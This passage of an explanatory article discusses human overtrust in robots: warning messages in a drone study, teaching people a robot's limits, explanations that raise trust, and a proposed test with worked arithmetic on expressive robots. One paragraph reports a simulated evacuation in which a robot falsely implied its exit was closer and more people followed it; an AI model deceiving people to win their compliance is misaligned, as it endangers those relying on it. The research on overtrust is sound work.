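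Only the written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", clearly did better than no warning. It also did significantly better than the cartoon drone. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked because it referred to the choice people were making, while the other cues only signalled caution. A worried face has the same weakness, because it doesn't tell people what to do differently.

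More checking didn't clearly lead to more accurate answers. People who got the written message ended up with the right answer 72% of the time, compared with 60% for people who got no warning, but the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. The groups were also small, because 78 of the 194 people who signed up steered the drone off course and didn't finish.

The system only works in practice if someone knows when the person would do better than the machine. In the experiment, the researchers knew because they controlled how reliable the drone was. A real robot would have to estimate its own reliability, so it could easily give warnings at the wrong times. The experiment didn't include false warnings. Some people may have just obeyed the message, and a false warning might have made them abandon a reliable drone just as readily.

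The system also lets the first mistake pass without a warning. That may be acceptable for repeated tasks, such as 30 road inspections or deciding every day whether to check on a pet feeder, but not for a pan of hot oil or a single escape from a burning building.

Later researchers have looked for better ways to time warnings, partly because it takes effort to monitor a machine's confidence. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes one method, Pred-RC, which decides when to show people the machine's confidence by predicting how seeing it would affect their reliance on the machine.

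### Teaching people a robot's limits

Makers could also tell people what a robot can't do, or show them. But a single demonstration may not work for long. In the cat-feeding experiment by Ullrich and colleagues, most of the effect of seeing the robot fail was gone after a week. Owners might need regular reminders, ideally from seeing their own robot fail.

Aroyo and colleagues call for education that helps people recognise when they shouldn't trust a machine. Using AI more may not teach this. In the circuit experiment by González-Oliveras and colleagues, students who used language models more than average were more likely to go along with the robot's wrong answers. But the researchers compared students on many characteristics, so this result could be due to chance.

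It may help to describe how a robot fails as well as how often, because people can't judge from a success rate how much damage a failure would do. In the online study by Sheidlower and colleagues, 71% of participants found it useful to know how a robot had failed at a similar task. Sheidlower's team also surveyed people who had watched a robot arm put cans of soup on a shelf, and one of them worried about a can landing on their ceramic tiles.

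Explanations can also increase overtrust. In the simulated evacuation by Nayyar and colleagues, more people followed a robot after it falsely implied that its exit was closer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a paper about conversations with language models, cites similar results for AI advice. In one experiment, explanations made people rely on the advice more without improving their decisions. In another, citations raised trust even when they gave weak support. The paper also cites evidence that making people think harder before accepting advice may reduce overreliance, although it takes effort.

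A robot's explanation is safer if it gives people a reason to limit their trust or something they can check. Hearing "I spilled two of the last ten pans" helps an owner decide whether to hand over the oil. "I'm careful because I have touch sensors" may be true, but the owner can't learn from it how often the robot spills.

### A test for makers and regulators

Makers and regulators could test whether a robot's expressions do more good than harm. They would compare an expressive and a neutral version of the same robot, with each version giving right advice to some people and wrong advice to others. González-Oliveras and colleagues ran part of this test, but they varied the robot's expression only when its advice was right. Suppose the full test produced these results.

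| | Neutral robot | Expressive robot |
|---|---|---|
| People who follow right advice | 80% | 90% |
| People who follow wrong advice | 40% | 60% |

Expression raises compliance with correct advice by 10 percentage points and compliance with wrong advice by 20 points. Whether that is good overall depends on how often the robot is right. The next table shows the effect per 1,000 pieces of advice.

| How often the advice is right | Extra right advice followed | Extra wrong advice followed |
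|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50 | 100 |
| 95% of the time | 95 | 10 |

If a robot's advice is right half the time, expression adds twice as much misplaced compliance as useful compliance. If the advice is right 95% of the time, expression adds more than nine times as much useful compliance as misplaced compliance. The two effects are equal when the advice is right two-thirds of the time.

So far, this treats following wrong advice as exactly as bad as following right advice is good. Suppose *r* is the share of advice that is right, and *a* and *b* are the increases in compliance with right and wrong advice. If *G* is the gain from following right advice and *H* is the harm from following wrong advice, expression does more good than harm when:

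*r* × *a* × *G* > (1 − *r*) × *b* × *H*

In the first guide robot example, going alone lost 10 units, a wrong turn lost 100, and following the robot lost nothing when it was right. Compared with going alone, following right advice therefore gains 10 units and following wrong advice loses 90. If the robot is right 95% of the time, expression leads people to follow 95 more pieces of right advice and 10 more pieces of wrong advice out of every 1,000. It gains 95 × 10 = 950 units and loses 10 × 90 = 900, a net benefit of only 50 units.

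If the robot is right 94% of the time, the gain falls to 940 units and the loss rises to 1,080, so the expressive version does more harm than good. Moving the robot to a new building or updating its software could easily reduce its reliability by one percentage point, and its face would look the same. A maker who relied on this calculation would have to keep measuring how often the robot is right.

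A robot that shows doubt at the right times should do better than this, because people would follow its correct advice more often and its wrong advice less often. Testers could check this only by letting the robot's own system control its expressions. If they scripted a worried look before every error, they would be testing a perfect estimate of when the robot is wrong, which the robot doesn't have.

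The wrong advice should also resemble the robot's real mistakes. If a guide robot usually fails by picking a plausible but blocked corridor, a test in which it points at a broom cupboard would make people seem better at spotting errors than they are. Participants should include the people who will use the robot, so a care robot should be tested with older people as well as students.

The test would have to be larger than most experiments in this field. If each person makes one decision, the test would need just under 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 40% to 60%. Showing that expression raises compliance with wrong advice more than with right advice would take about 570 people in each of the four groups. Having each person make several decisions would reduce these numbers.

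Before deciding, participants should also say how likely they think the robot is to be wrong. Their answers would help testers tell whether the expressive version misleads people about its reliability or is just harder to refuse.
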